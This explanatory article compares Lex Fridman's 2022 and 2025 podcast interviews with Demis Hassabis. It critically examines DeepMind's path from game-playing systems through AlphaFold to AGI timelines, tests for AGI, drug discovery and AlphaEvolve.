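# Lex Fridman's interviews with Demis Hassabis on AGI and DeepMind's approach

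## What are the two interviews, and what is DeepMind's approach?

Podcast host Lex Fridman has interviewed Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, twice, in July 2022 and July 2025. Both conversations center on Hassabis's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that matches all the cognitive functions of the human brain without large gaps, and to have scientists use it on problems they cannot solve alone. Between the interviews, he went from running a research laboratory to running Google's main AI division, and he won a Nobel Prize. Comparing the two conversations is interesting largely because it shows which of his views changed with the job.

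### Hassabis and Fridman

Hassabis came to AI through games. In the 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, he recalled starting chess at about four, buying a ZX Spectrum home computer at about eight with winnings from a competition, and writing his first AI program at about 12. It played Othello because his Commodore Amiga was not powerful enough for chess. At 16 or 17 he was working professionally on Theme Park, an amusement-park simulation that sold millions of copies. He later worked on the early stages of Black & White, in which the player raises a creature that grows kind or cruel depending on how it is treated. In 2022 he still rated the game the most impressive example in a computer game of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards for good results. He went on to earn a doctorate in neuroscience and hold a research post at MIT,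 and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

Hassabis's title has changed since the interviews. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, an August 2026 message to staff from Sundar Pichai and Hassabis, said that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery business. Google's *Featured authors* page gives him the same two titles. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change along with a delayed flagship model and several departures. In the 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis had credited Google's recovery in the AI race to a team under Kavukcuoglu, Jeff Dean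 and Oriol Vinyals, and had cited Noam Shazeer as an example of the depth of his research staff. A year later, by Nolan's account, Dean and Vinyals were leaving to start a company and Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI.

Fridman is a computer scientist who has worked on AI at MIT, and he interviews as a fellow programmer. He also likes questions that nobody can answer. He opened the 2022 interview by asking whether he himself was a program Hassabis had written to interview people, and near the end he asked what single question Hassabis would put to the first AGI. He openly admires Hassabis, and in 2022 told him he might very well win a Nobel Prize, two years before he did. This warmth both helps and hurts the interviews as evidence, because Hassabis gets room to lay out long chains of reasoning but seldom has to defend one against a prepared objection.

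### The two conversations

Episode 299 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Demis Hassabis*, came out on 1 July 2022 and lasts about two hours and ten minutes. It starts with the Turing test and Hassabis's childhood, then covers AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes), nuclear fusion and quantum chemistry. Later topics include aliens, consciousness, the corrupting effect of power and Hassabis's habit of working until four or five in the morning.

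Episode 475, the podcast's *Demis Hassabis* (2025), followed on 23 July 2025. It is the longer of the two interviews; CEOInterviews.AI's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) lists a re-upload at 154 minutes. The podcast's chapter list begins with patterns in nature and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It then covers video generation, simulating a living cell, the path to AGI, energy, the competition for AI talent and the future of programming. A late chapter covers p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI, or civilisation's own actions, will end in catastrophe.

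The two transcripts differ in quality. Speech-recognition software produced the 2022 transcript, which has no speaker names and a fair number of mishearings, such as "tenants" for tenets, "Jeff Hinton" for Geoff Hinton, and "God" for Gato, a DeepMind model. Humans produced the 2025 transcript, which carries a warning about possible errors and does contain some. For example, AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs, appears as "AlphaVol". These errors rarely hide the meaning, but the exact wording of a 2022 quotation is less reliable than its meaning.

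In 2023, between the two interviews, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, as 21CTO reported in *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and both men reported to Pichai. The new job put Hassabis in charge of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and brought him into a commercial race. In the 2025 interview he estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the breakthroughs underpinning modern AI came from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind. He gave no count to support the estimate, and as head of Google DeepMind he was not a neutral judge.

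The other event was the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won for AlphaFold, sharing the prize with the biochemist David Baker, who won for protein design. Hassabis had already won the 2023 Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences for AlphaFold, according to the introduction to Manyika and Hassabis's dialogue on AI and science. The first topic of the 2025 interview came from his Nobel lecture.

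### The plan of 2010

In the 2022 interview, Hassabis described DeepMind's mission as "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". The mission dated from 2010, when he said almost nobody in industry was talking about AI. Venture capitalists gave the founders strange looks, though "a few kooky people" did invest. The founders stopped mentioning the plan to their professors, who would have thought it was career suicide. At MIT, Hassabis had met researchers who had tried hard to make AI work in the 1990s, mostly with logic-based systems, and had concluded that it didn't. He was pleased to hear this because it meant his own approach was different.

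The plan's first step helps with its second only if what a laboratory learns on one kind of problem, such as board games, carries over to others, such as curing disease. In 2010, Hassabis and Legg had several reasons to think that this had become possible.

One was deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units by adjusting the strength of each connection until the outputs are right. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had recently made it work in universities, and companies had not noticed. Another was computing power. Engineers had designed graphics chips for video games, and the games industry had made them cheap. The chips also suited neural networks, because both graphics and neural networks rely mainly on multiplying large tables of numbers.

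The founders also believed in reinforcement learning, which had a thin record at the time. Hassabis's reason came from neuroscience: the primate brain appears to use it. In one form, temporal-difference learning, a system keeps an estimate V of how much reward lies ahead. After each step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In this formula, r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the system raises its earlier estimate. Over many rounds, these increases spread backwards from the reward to the events that predict it. In the 1990s, researchers recording from monkeys found dopamine cells that behave much like δ. The cells fire when the monkey gets an unexpected sip of juice, but once it has learned that a signal precedes the juice, they fire at the signal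 instead.

Hassabis used findings like this for hints about which architectures and algorithms to pursue, and had no plan to copy the brain neuron by neuron. The dopamine result is decent evidence that trial-and-error learning can be part of a working intelligence. It doesn't settle whether such learning can be most of one, because a monkey is also born with a brain shaped by a very long period of evolution.

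The last piece was a theory. Turing and Shannon had given computer science its mathematical foundations, and Hassabis was waiting for someone to do the same for AGI. He found a candidate in AIXI, which Legg had worked on with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI describes an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of those programs. Running it would require infinite computing power and memory, as Hassabis acknowledged. He called it a "theoretical proof" of universal intelligence, but that overstates it. AIXI is closer to a definition of the target, and it gives little guidance on how to approach it with a finite machine. But the ideal agent learns by reinforcement, so the theory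 supported the same approach as the evidence from monkeys.

Hassabis said in 2022 that ideas mattered most in those early years. He expected engineering and data to matter more as AGI came closer because of the results from scaling, which means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models. To keep producing new ideas, he modelled DeepMind on Bell Labs in its best years and brought together neuroscientists, mathematicians, engineers and game developers, with philosophers and physicists joining later.

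### Why games

Hassabis was a student in 1997 when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He was more impressed by Kasparov than by the machine, because Kasparov could play chess at roughly its level and also ride a bicycle, speak several languages and do politics with the same brain. Deep Blue's programmers had written the knowledge of grandmasters into it by hand, and it could not even play noughts and crosses. Hassabis thought it lacked generality and learning, and DeepMind set out to use games to develop AI that had both.

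In the 2022 interview, Hassabis gives mostly practical reasons for using games. A game has a score or at least a winner, so the reward is easy to specify. A computer can play millions of games in parallel, so data is easy to generate. People have played Go for thousands of years, so researchers know how good humans can get, and they can test a finished system against the strongest players. Progress can be measured numerically, so a team quickly finds out whether an idea is working. Hassabis also knew good game engineers from his earlier career and hired several.

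Few scientific problems share these advantages of games, which have a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. Fridman remarked in 2022 that physical systems are less suited to learning by self-play. DeepMind has responded partly by choosing problems that offer some of these advantages. When Hassabis explained the laboratory's work on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, he noted with approval that the physicists already had a simulator.

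### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, according to Hassabis in 2025. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no program can check them all. He recalled that when DeepMind took on the game, people thought a winning program was impossible or at least a decade away.

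The 2015 and 2016 version of AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explored possible continuations, mostly along the lines that looked best so far. People supplied records of human games to start from, the rules, and design choices specific to Go. Hassabis said the aim at that stage was to reach world-champion level "no matter how we did it". DeepMind then removed these human contributions one at a time.

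AlphaGo Zero stopped using human games and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to better match the search's move choices and predict the games' results. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

AlphaZero dropped the knowledge specific to Go. Hassabis gives the example of symmetry. A Go position means the same thing if the board is rotated or mirrored, and the earlier system used that fact. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. Hassabis said that without such built-in assumptions, one program could learn any two-player game from scratch. DeepMind showed this on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

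MuZero no longer needed to be given the rules. It learned a model of what tends to follow from each action and ran its search inside that model, so it could play computer games as well as board games.

The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero is the best support in either interview for the claim that a learning system can replace hand-built knowledge, but even MuZero needs someone to define what counts as winning. Hassabis said in 2022 that building AlphaZero or MuZero first would have been very hard or impossible, partly because the team learned so much from AlphaGo and partly for psychological reasons, since it was hard enough to believe that they could master Go alone.

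### Move 37

The most famous result in this line of systems came from the first, AlphaGo, which had the most human help. In March 2016 it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention called for a move closer to the edge. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. According to DeepMind, the network trained on human games estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. In both interviews, "move 37" is shorthand for machine originality.

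Hassabis explained the move a little differently in each interview. In 2022 he traced it to the millions of games that AlphaGo had played against itself. In 2025 he said the tree search "found" it. The accounts are compatible, since self-play improved the system's judgement and the search used that judgement to explore beyond what a human would try. The change of emphasis still matters because by 2025 he was presenting search on top of a learned model as a general way to discover new things.

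Hassabis has been careful not to overstate the originality of Move 37. In the 2022 interview he described three levels of creativity. The lowest is interpolation, such as producing an average cat from millions of pictures of cats. Move 37 belongs to the next level, extrapolation, because it went beyond anything in the human record but stayed within a game humans had devised. The highest level would be inventing a game as good as Go, which he did not think any AI system could do at the time.

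## What do AlphaFold and the other science projects show?

AlphaFold was DeepMind's first big attempt to apply what it had learned from games to science. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hassabis called it the most complex system DeepMind had built and probably the most meaningful. By 2025 he was also using it as evidence that ordinary computers can learn almost any pattern found in nature. Much less evidence supports that broader claim than the protein result, which is very strong.

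### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in about 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order. In the body the chain folds into a 3D shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Drug designers need to know the shape to work out where on the protein's surface a drug will bind. Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, speculated in his Nobel lecture that it should be possible to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, but didn't say how. Hassabis compared this to Fermat's marginal note about his last theorem.

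Experimenters could already find protein shapes, but slowly. They usually had to crystallise the protein, which doesn't work for some proteins, and then use expensive X-ray equipment or electron microscopes. Hassabis's rule of thumb was that one protein took one student an entire PhD.

Calculation looked hopeless because of a point that Cyrus Levinthal made in the 1960s. A chain of 150 amino acids has roughly 300 angles that can vary. If each angle has ten possible settings, the chain has 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to check one by one. Yet real proteins often fold in milliseconds. (In 2022 Hassabis attached this number to an average protein of perhaps 2,000 amino acids, which is several times too long, but the argument works anyway.)

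Levinthal's number rules out checking every shape, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and a child can still sort one, because each comparison narrows down where a card belongs. Similarly, forces between the parts of a folding chain pull it towards shapes with lower energy, so it never takes on most of the others.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

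AlphaFold 1 predicted the distance between every pair of amino acids in a protein, and a separate program then looked for a 3D shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 produced the shape directly, so errors in the shape could guide the training of the whole network. Hassabis said in 2022 that DeepMind had always found such "end to end" systems better, probably because a system learns the constraints of a problem better than its designers can specify them.

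His summary, that AlphaFold 2 went straight from the amino-acid sequence to the structure, leaves out an important input. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which Hassabis co-wrote, explains that the network also receives the sequences of related proteins, which contain clues about the shape. If two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other.

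The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates the two tables from each other through 48 blocks of processing. The pair table has to describe something that can exist in space, so for any three amino acids A, B and C the distances must satisfy:

d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C)

The designers therefore arranged the updates around triangles, so the entries for two sides help correct the entry for the third. A final module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process a few times.

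Training data was scarce. Hassabis said 40 years of experiments had produced only about 150,000 structures, while Jumper and colleagues count around 100,000 unique proteins. The two figures are compatible, since experimenters often publish several structures of the same protein. To get more data, the team had a trained network predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences and kept the most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. Hassabis called this step "critical to AlphaFold working". According to the paper, the network could reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone, but the extra step improved it considerably.

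AlphaFold 2 contains a lot of human knowledge. Hassabis counted more than 30 component algorithms and mentioned built-in constraints from physics and evolutionary biology, such as the angles of chemical bonds. DeepMind had removed built-in human knowledge from its game systems as it moved from AlphaGo to MuZero. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that learning can solve a scientific problem when experts design the system around it, but weaker evidence that a general learner could solve one without those experts.

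### Predicting a shape and simulating folding

The best test of AlphaFold 2 was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. To score a prediction, the judges lay it over the experimental structure and measure the distance d between the two at each of N amino acids. The error is:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

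Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On a larger set of 3,144 protein chains, all published after the team had fixed its training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. These error figures leave out the worst-placed 5 per cent of each structure. The network also gives useful estimates of how reliable each part of its prediction is.

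Fridman introduced AlphaFold 2 in 2022 as the system that "solved protein folding", and Hassabis described it in much the same way. The AlphaFold 2 paper's claim covers only structure prediction, which is one part of the folding problem. AlphaFold 2 does not simulate how the chain reaches its final shape, which is a separate question. While refining a structure, the network often breaks the chain into disconnected pieces, which a real protein could not do while folding. By 2025 Hassabis was calling AlphaFold's output a "static picture".

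A single predicted shape doesn't explain how some proteins change shape when they bind to something, or how a protein folds the wrong way. This matters for medicine, and Hassabis mentioned a conjecture that Alzheimer's disease results from a misfolded protein.

Even so, static pictures turned out to be very useful. Hassabis said in 2022 that DeepMind had predicted the structures of all of the roughly 20,000 human proteins over one Christmas, and that more than 500,000 researchers had used AlphaFold within a year. Four research groups combined its predictions with low-resolution experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring-shaped gateway into the cell nucleus. Biologists had been trying to do this for decades without success.

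### Is AlphaFold "model plus search"?

In the 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hassabis explained AlphaGo and AlphaFold the same way. He said that both problems have too many possibilities to check, and that in both cases DeepMind built a model that "guided the search in a smart way". This describes AlphaGo well, which compared many possible continuations before each move, but it fits AlphaFold 2 poorly.

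AlphaFold 2 repeatedly refines one candidate structure rather than generating many alternatives, scoring them and going back to an earlier one when a line of search fails. AlphaFold 1 was closer to the recipe, because a learned table of distances guided a separate search for a shape. DeepMind got its breakthrough with a new design that dropped this search, and in 2022 Hassabis cited that change as a reason the system improved.

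One could call AlphaFold's repeated refinement a kind of search. Training is also a search for good network settings, but that is true of every neural network, so describing AlphaFold as search for that reason would not distinguish it from the others.

Hassabis's approach of combining a model with search makes more sense for problems where nobody knows what a good answer looks like than for predicting a protein's shape, where the answer already exists in nature. He described the approach in 2025 while discussing AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an evolutionary procedure selects among them. He said that the model captures what is already known and the search lets the system find something new, as long as it has an objective to optimize.

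### The conjecture about nature

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on a non-quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He told Fridman in 2025 that such lectures are supposed to be a little provocative.

His reason was that nature isn't random. Evolution shapes living things, weathering shapes mountains, and planets' orbits have lasted because they are stable. He called this "survival of the stablest". A system shaped by such a process should have structure, which a neural network may be able to learn and use to avoid a blind search. He made an exception for factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn and a quantum computer may be necessary. He also thought chaotic systems could be difficult, because tiny initial differences lead to unrelated outcomes.

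The argument is strongest for proteins. A random chain of amino acids usually won't settle into a single stable shape, and an organism that depended on such a chain would do badly. Evolution has therefore favored proteins that do settle into one, a property close to what makes their shapes predictable.

The argument is much weaker for mountains and asteroids. A rock can last for a billion years in almost any shape, so you can't infer much about its shape from its survival. Selection can also favour unpredictability. Some parasites survive by changing their surface proteins faster than the immune system can recognise them.

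The conjecture also needs a definition of "efficiently". In a standard definition from learning theory, the learner sees random examples from some source and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The time and the number of examples may grow only as fixed powers of the problem's size, 1/ε and 1/δ. Under this definition, a pattern can be easy to produce but impossible to learn efficiently. Cryptographers have designed functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but that, on standard assumptions, no efficient learner can predict from examples.

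So a network can't necessarily learn a pattern just because nature produces it quickly. Hassabis needs selection to rule out the unlearnable cases, and he also needs a way to recognise structure in advance. Otherwise, whenever learning fails, a defender can say that the system had no structure to learn.

### Does it bear on P versus NP?

Hassabis said in 2025 that the limits of such systems bear directly on the P versus NP question. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class whose answers are quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A method counts only if it is quick on every instance, including the worst cases.

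AlphaFold could predict the structure of every natural protein perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether P equals NP. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In this version the protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid, one of which avoids water, and the task is to find the arrangement with the most contacts between water-avoiding beads. The proof uses strings constructed to encode other hard problems. Cells have no use for proteins like these, and a real chain of this kind would probably get stuck while folding, so AlphaFold doesn't have to work on them.

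Fridman suggested getting around the difficulty by doing an enormous amount of computing in advance, storing the result in a model, and then using it to solve hard problems quickly. Complexity theorists have studied a version of this, in which a program gets a stored table of manageable size for each size of problem. If such tables were enough to solve every problem in NP quickly, a hierarchy of apparently harder problem classes would collapse to its second level, which few theorists expect.

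If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a short rule that fits a set of examples whenever one exists, because it can quickly check a proposed rule against the examples. Much of Hassabis's conjecture would then follow for patterns that have such rules. But the conjecture could also be true if P and NP are different.

Hassabis said he was working with a few colleagues, in his spare time, on whether there should be a new class of problems that neural networks can solve and that correspond to natural systems. Fridman suggested calling it "learnable natural systems". This class suits the conjecture better than P versus NP does, because it would concern the cases that nature produces.

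### Video, weather and plasma

Hassabis's other main example in 2025 was Veo, Google's video-generation model. He used to write physics engines for games and knew how hard it is to program realistic liquids, so he was struck by Veo's clips of liquid squeezing through hydraulic presses. He said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn such things. Veo seemed to have learned an "intuitive physics", like a child's, from videos.

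The surprise about passive learning is reasonable, but the clips are weak evidence about fluid dynamics. A video can look right without the correct pressures and speeds, which an engineer solving the equations of fluid flow needs. Hassabis said that the eight seconds of video were hard to fault "at least at a glance".

Weather forecasting is better evidence, because forecasters can compare each prediction with what happened. Hassabis said DeepMind's forecasting systems were the best in the world and beat traditional ones based on fluid dynamics. But such systems train on reconstructions of past weather that meteorologists make by combining observations with a conventional physics model, so they don't learn from observations alone.

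Weather also shows what chaos does to the conjecture. A small initial error grows roughly as:

error(t) ≈ error(0) × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate at which nearby states drift apart. Making the starting measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast's useful range by only a fixed time, (ln 10)/λ. A network that forecasts the coming week very well can still be useless for a date three months away.

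In the 2022 interview, Hassabis also described a fusion project with EPFL, a Swiss technical university. A reinforcement-learning controller adjusted the magnetic fields around the plasma in a test reactor and held the plasma in several chosen shapes. In another project, DeepMind trained a model to approximate the quantum behaviour of electrons, using simulations run on its own computers.

DeepMind picks problems that suit its methods, so its successes are weaker evidence about nature as a whole than they seem.

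### From proteins to a virtual cell

The most ambitious biology project is a simulation of a whole living cell. In 2022 Hassabis called it his dream and gave a timeline of "maybe in the next 10 years". Biologists would run most of their experiments on the simulation and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. He said it took about ten years to go from identifying a target in the body to a drug candidate, and he hoped to cut that by a factor of ten.

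In the 2025 interview, Hassabis described a more detailed plan but gave no date for it. AlphaFold supplies the static shapes of proteins. The next step is AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Later steps would be to model a whole pathway, which is a chain of interactions such as one involved in cancer, and then a complete yeast cell. Yeast is a good candidate because biologists understand it well and a single cell is the whole organism.

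Hassabis hoped to model the cell at the level of proteins, without simulating every atom. Fridman pointed out that processes in a cell run at very different speeds. Hassabis agreed that this would be hard and suggested linking several simulations, each covering a different timescale.

AlphaGenome, which DeepMind introduced in June 2025, predicts how small changes in DNA affect molecular processes such as gene activity. Fridman described it as linking mutations to "actual function", but a change in a gene's activity is several steps away from a change in the health of a cell or a person.

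Data may be the biggest obstacle to building a virtual cell. AlphaFold learned from decades of protein structures, which were already in the form it needed to predict. A virtual cell needs records of how cells of many kinds respond to many kinds of intervention, and researchers are still producing those. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced in October that a group of funders had committed $1.8 billion in money, data, computing and measurement technology to this work. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together providing $300 million of it. The cell project is therefore at an earlier stage than protein prediction was when DeepMind took it up.

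### Isomorphic Labs and the wait for a drug

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, is trying to use these models to develop medicines. Its work is closer to "model plus search" than AlphaFold 2 was, because the company must search a vast number of possible molecules for one that binds to its target and also works as a drug. Fortune (2025) reported that by the month of the second interview, the company had research deals with Novartis and Eli Lilly and was designing its own drugs for cancer and immune disorders.

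In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. This is an important problem in drug design, but a molecule can bind exactly as predicted and still be toxic, or act on a target that turns out not to matter for the disease.

Isomorphic Labs' schedule for testing drugs in people has slipped. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that Hassabis expected the first clinical trials by the end of 2026. The previous year, he had said they would start by the end of 2025. He later said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which comes before tests in people, according to Quartz (2026).

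Investors don't seem to mind the wait for clinical trials. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November and reported positive preclinical results in its cancer and immunology programmes. Pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) put the total raised at more than $7.7 billion and noted that the company had not yet moved a drug candidate into trials. Five years without a trial isn't unusual for a new drug company, and is well within the ten years that Hassabis cited in 2022 for the early stages alone. It is slow only by the standard he set for Isomorphic. In the November announcement he spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials" but gave no date.

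## How and when does Hassabis expect AGI, and how would we know?

Hassabis gave no date for AGI in his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman came closest to asking for one when he asked whether an AI system would earn a Nobel Prize this century. Hassabis said that it depended on what kind of AI people built, and that "one day" a system might come up with something like general relativity on its own.

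In the 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman told Hassabis, "You've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030." Hassabis corrected this to a 50 per cent chance within five years, which leaves an equal chance that AGI comes later or not at all.

Hassabis sets what he called "quite a high" bar for AGI because he regards the human brain as roughly a general-purpose computer, judging by the civilisation people have built with it. He described the AI of 2025 as a "jagged intelligence" that was very good at some things, badly flawed at others, and not yet capable of true invention.

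### Scaling or new ideas

In 2022 Hassabis counted three or four big leaps in AI since 2010, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thought AGI might need a few more, and that scale was necessary but "perhaps not sufficient". By 2025 he gave even odds that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and said that if it wasn't, AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. DeepMind was putting about half of its resources into new ideas.

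The case for scaling rests on a regularity that researchers have measured many times. A language model's average error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as the computing power that goes into training it, C, goes up:

L(C) = L₀ + kC^(−a)

L₀ is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and a are fitted to experiments. The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by only about 11 per cent. The formula also doesn't show how low L must go before a model can invent things, so someone can fully accept the scaling laws and still be as undecided as Hassabis.

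Fridman asked whether progress would stall. Hassabis saw "a lot more room" in all three places where laboratories add computing power: the initial training on huge amounts of data, further training, and the time a finished model spends working on an answer. He wasn't very worried about running out of human data, because a model that can simulate a subject well enough can generate more examples, as long as they resemble the real thing.

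He also said he rather likes it when the work gets harder, because DeepMind is better placed to invent than to follow. Even odds suit the head of a laboratory that has both Google's computers and a large research staff.

His two 50 per cent figures constrain each other. Let s be the chance of AGI by 2030 if scaling is enough, and b the chance if it isn't. Then:

0.5s + 0.5b = 0.5, so s + b = 1

If s is 80 per cent, b must be 20 per cent. So a person who is confident that scaling, if it works at all, would produce AGI by 2030 must doubt that a missing breakthrough would arrive by then. Fridman didn't ask Hassabis how he would divide his estimate between the two cases.

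### Invention and research taste

In 2022 Hassabis thought that AI had not yet reached invention, the highest of his three levels of creativity. He described what he would ask of a human designer if he wanted a game as good as Go. The game should take five minutes to learn, many lifetimes to master, and three or four hours to play, and it should be beautiful. At the time, nobody could give an AI system such an abstract instruction.

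By 2025 anyone could type that instruction into a chatbot, and Hassabis's complaint was now that the system wouldn't know how to narrow the request down to something it could work on.

Fridman separately asked whether AI scientists could have "research taste", a term he took from an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others on the steps to superintelligence. Hassabis thought taste would be among the hardest things to imitate. He said that professional scientists are all technically good, and that a sense of which question to ask distinguishes the great ones.

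He described a good hypothesis as one that splits the space of possibilities in two, so that you learn something whether it turns out true or false. Information theory gives this a precise form. If a hypothesis has probability p, then a conclusive test of it yields on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. H is largest, at one bit, when p is one half. For a hypothesis that you are already 99 per cent sure of, it is about 0.08. Twenty perfect splits would pick out one possibility from about a million. But a coin toss also yields one bit, and nobody learns any physics from it. The formula assumes that someone has already chosen possibilities worth separating, and that choice is the part that requires taste.

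### How would we know?

Hassabis already had doubts about the Turing test in 2022. He read Turing's 1950 paper as a thought experiment, since it doesn't specify what the judge should know or how long the judge gets. He wanted to test systems on thousands or even millions of tasks instead. Fridman still found the Turing test compelling, because people move between very different kinds of understanding in conversation. Hassabis agreed with comparing a machine with a person, but wanted the comparison to cover actions and creativity as well as text.

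The 2025 version has two parts. The first is a check for consistency. A system would attempt tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do, and then a few hundred of the world's top experts would have a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. The second is a search for what Hassabis called "lighthouse moments", such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, or deriving special and general relativity from texts written up to 1900. He would want to see several, in more than one field.

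Fridman objected that the experts would take the system's achievements for granted within weeks and then criticize whatever it still got wrong. He said people have obvious limits too, and gave his own way of talking as an example. He thought one or two astonishing results might be more convincing than 10,000 tasks. Hassabis agreed that he would look for such results, but kept the expert trial and didn't say how serious a flaw would have to be for the system to fail. Fridman's objection is a good one, because a few hundred specialists with two months could find an obvious flaw in any human being. The trial therefore needs a human comparison or a list of disqualifying failures agreed in advance.

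The relativity test has a different problem, which is that a system could match a typical person's mind in every respect and still fail, because almost nobody who knew the physics of 1900 went on to discover relativity. Hassabis is in effect asking for what the best human brains have done.

The test would also be hard to run cleanly. The surviving text from before 1900 is a small fraction of what a current model trains on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to read. A success would be suspect if later knowledge had leaked in through a misdated book or an editor's footnote. The experimenters also know the answer, and just telling the system to reconcile electromagnetism with mechanics would give away the right question. Hassabis said in 2022 that it is hard to establish exactly what scientists knew at the time of a great discovery.

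Later accounts of the test give other cut-off dates. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a system that learns only what people knew up to 1911 and must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a cut-off of 1901 and says the system must produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. These tests aren't equally hard, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, so the system would start with two of the main ingredients of general relativity. In the version Hassabis gave Fridman, the system had to derive both special and general relativity from the physics of 1900.

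Although the game test is easier to set up, its results are harder to judge. Fridman had suggested in 2022 that an AI could learn a new game by self-play, and that taking a long time to master it would be a sign of depth. This would cover everything on Hassabis's list except beauty.

### AlphaEvolve and self-improvement

Fridman suggested in 2025 that AlphaEvolve might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then builds an even better one. People give AlphaEvolve a starting program and an automatic way of scoring changes to it. AlphaEvolve then uses the best versions to produce the next round.

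DeepMind had reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It had also shortened Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent, so it was already helping in a small way to develop the models it was built on.

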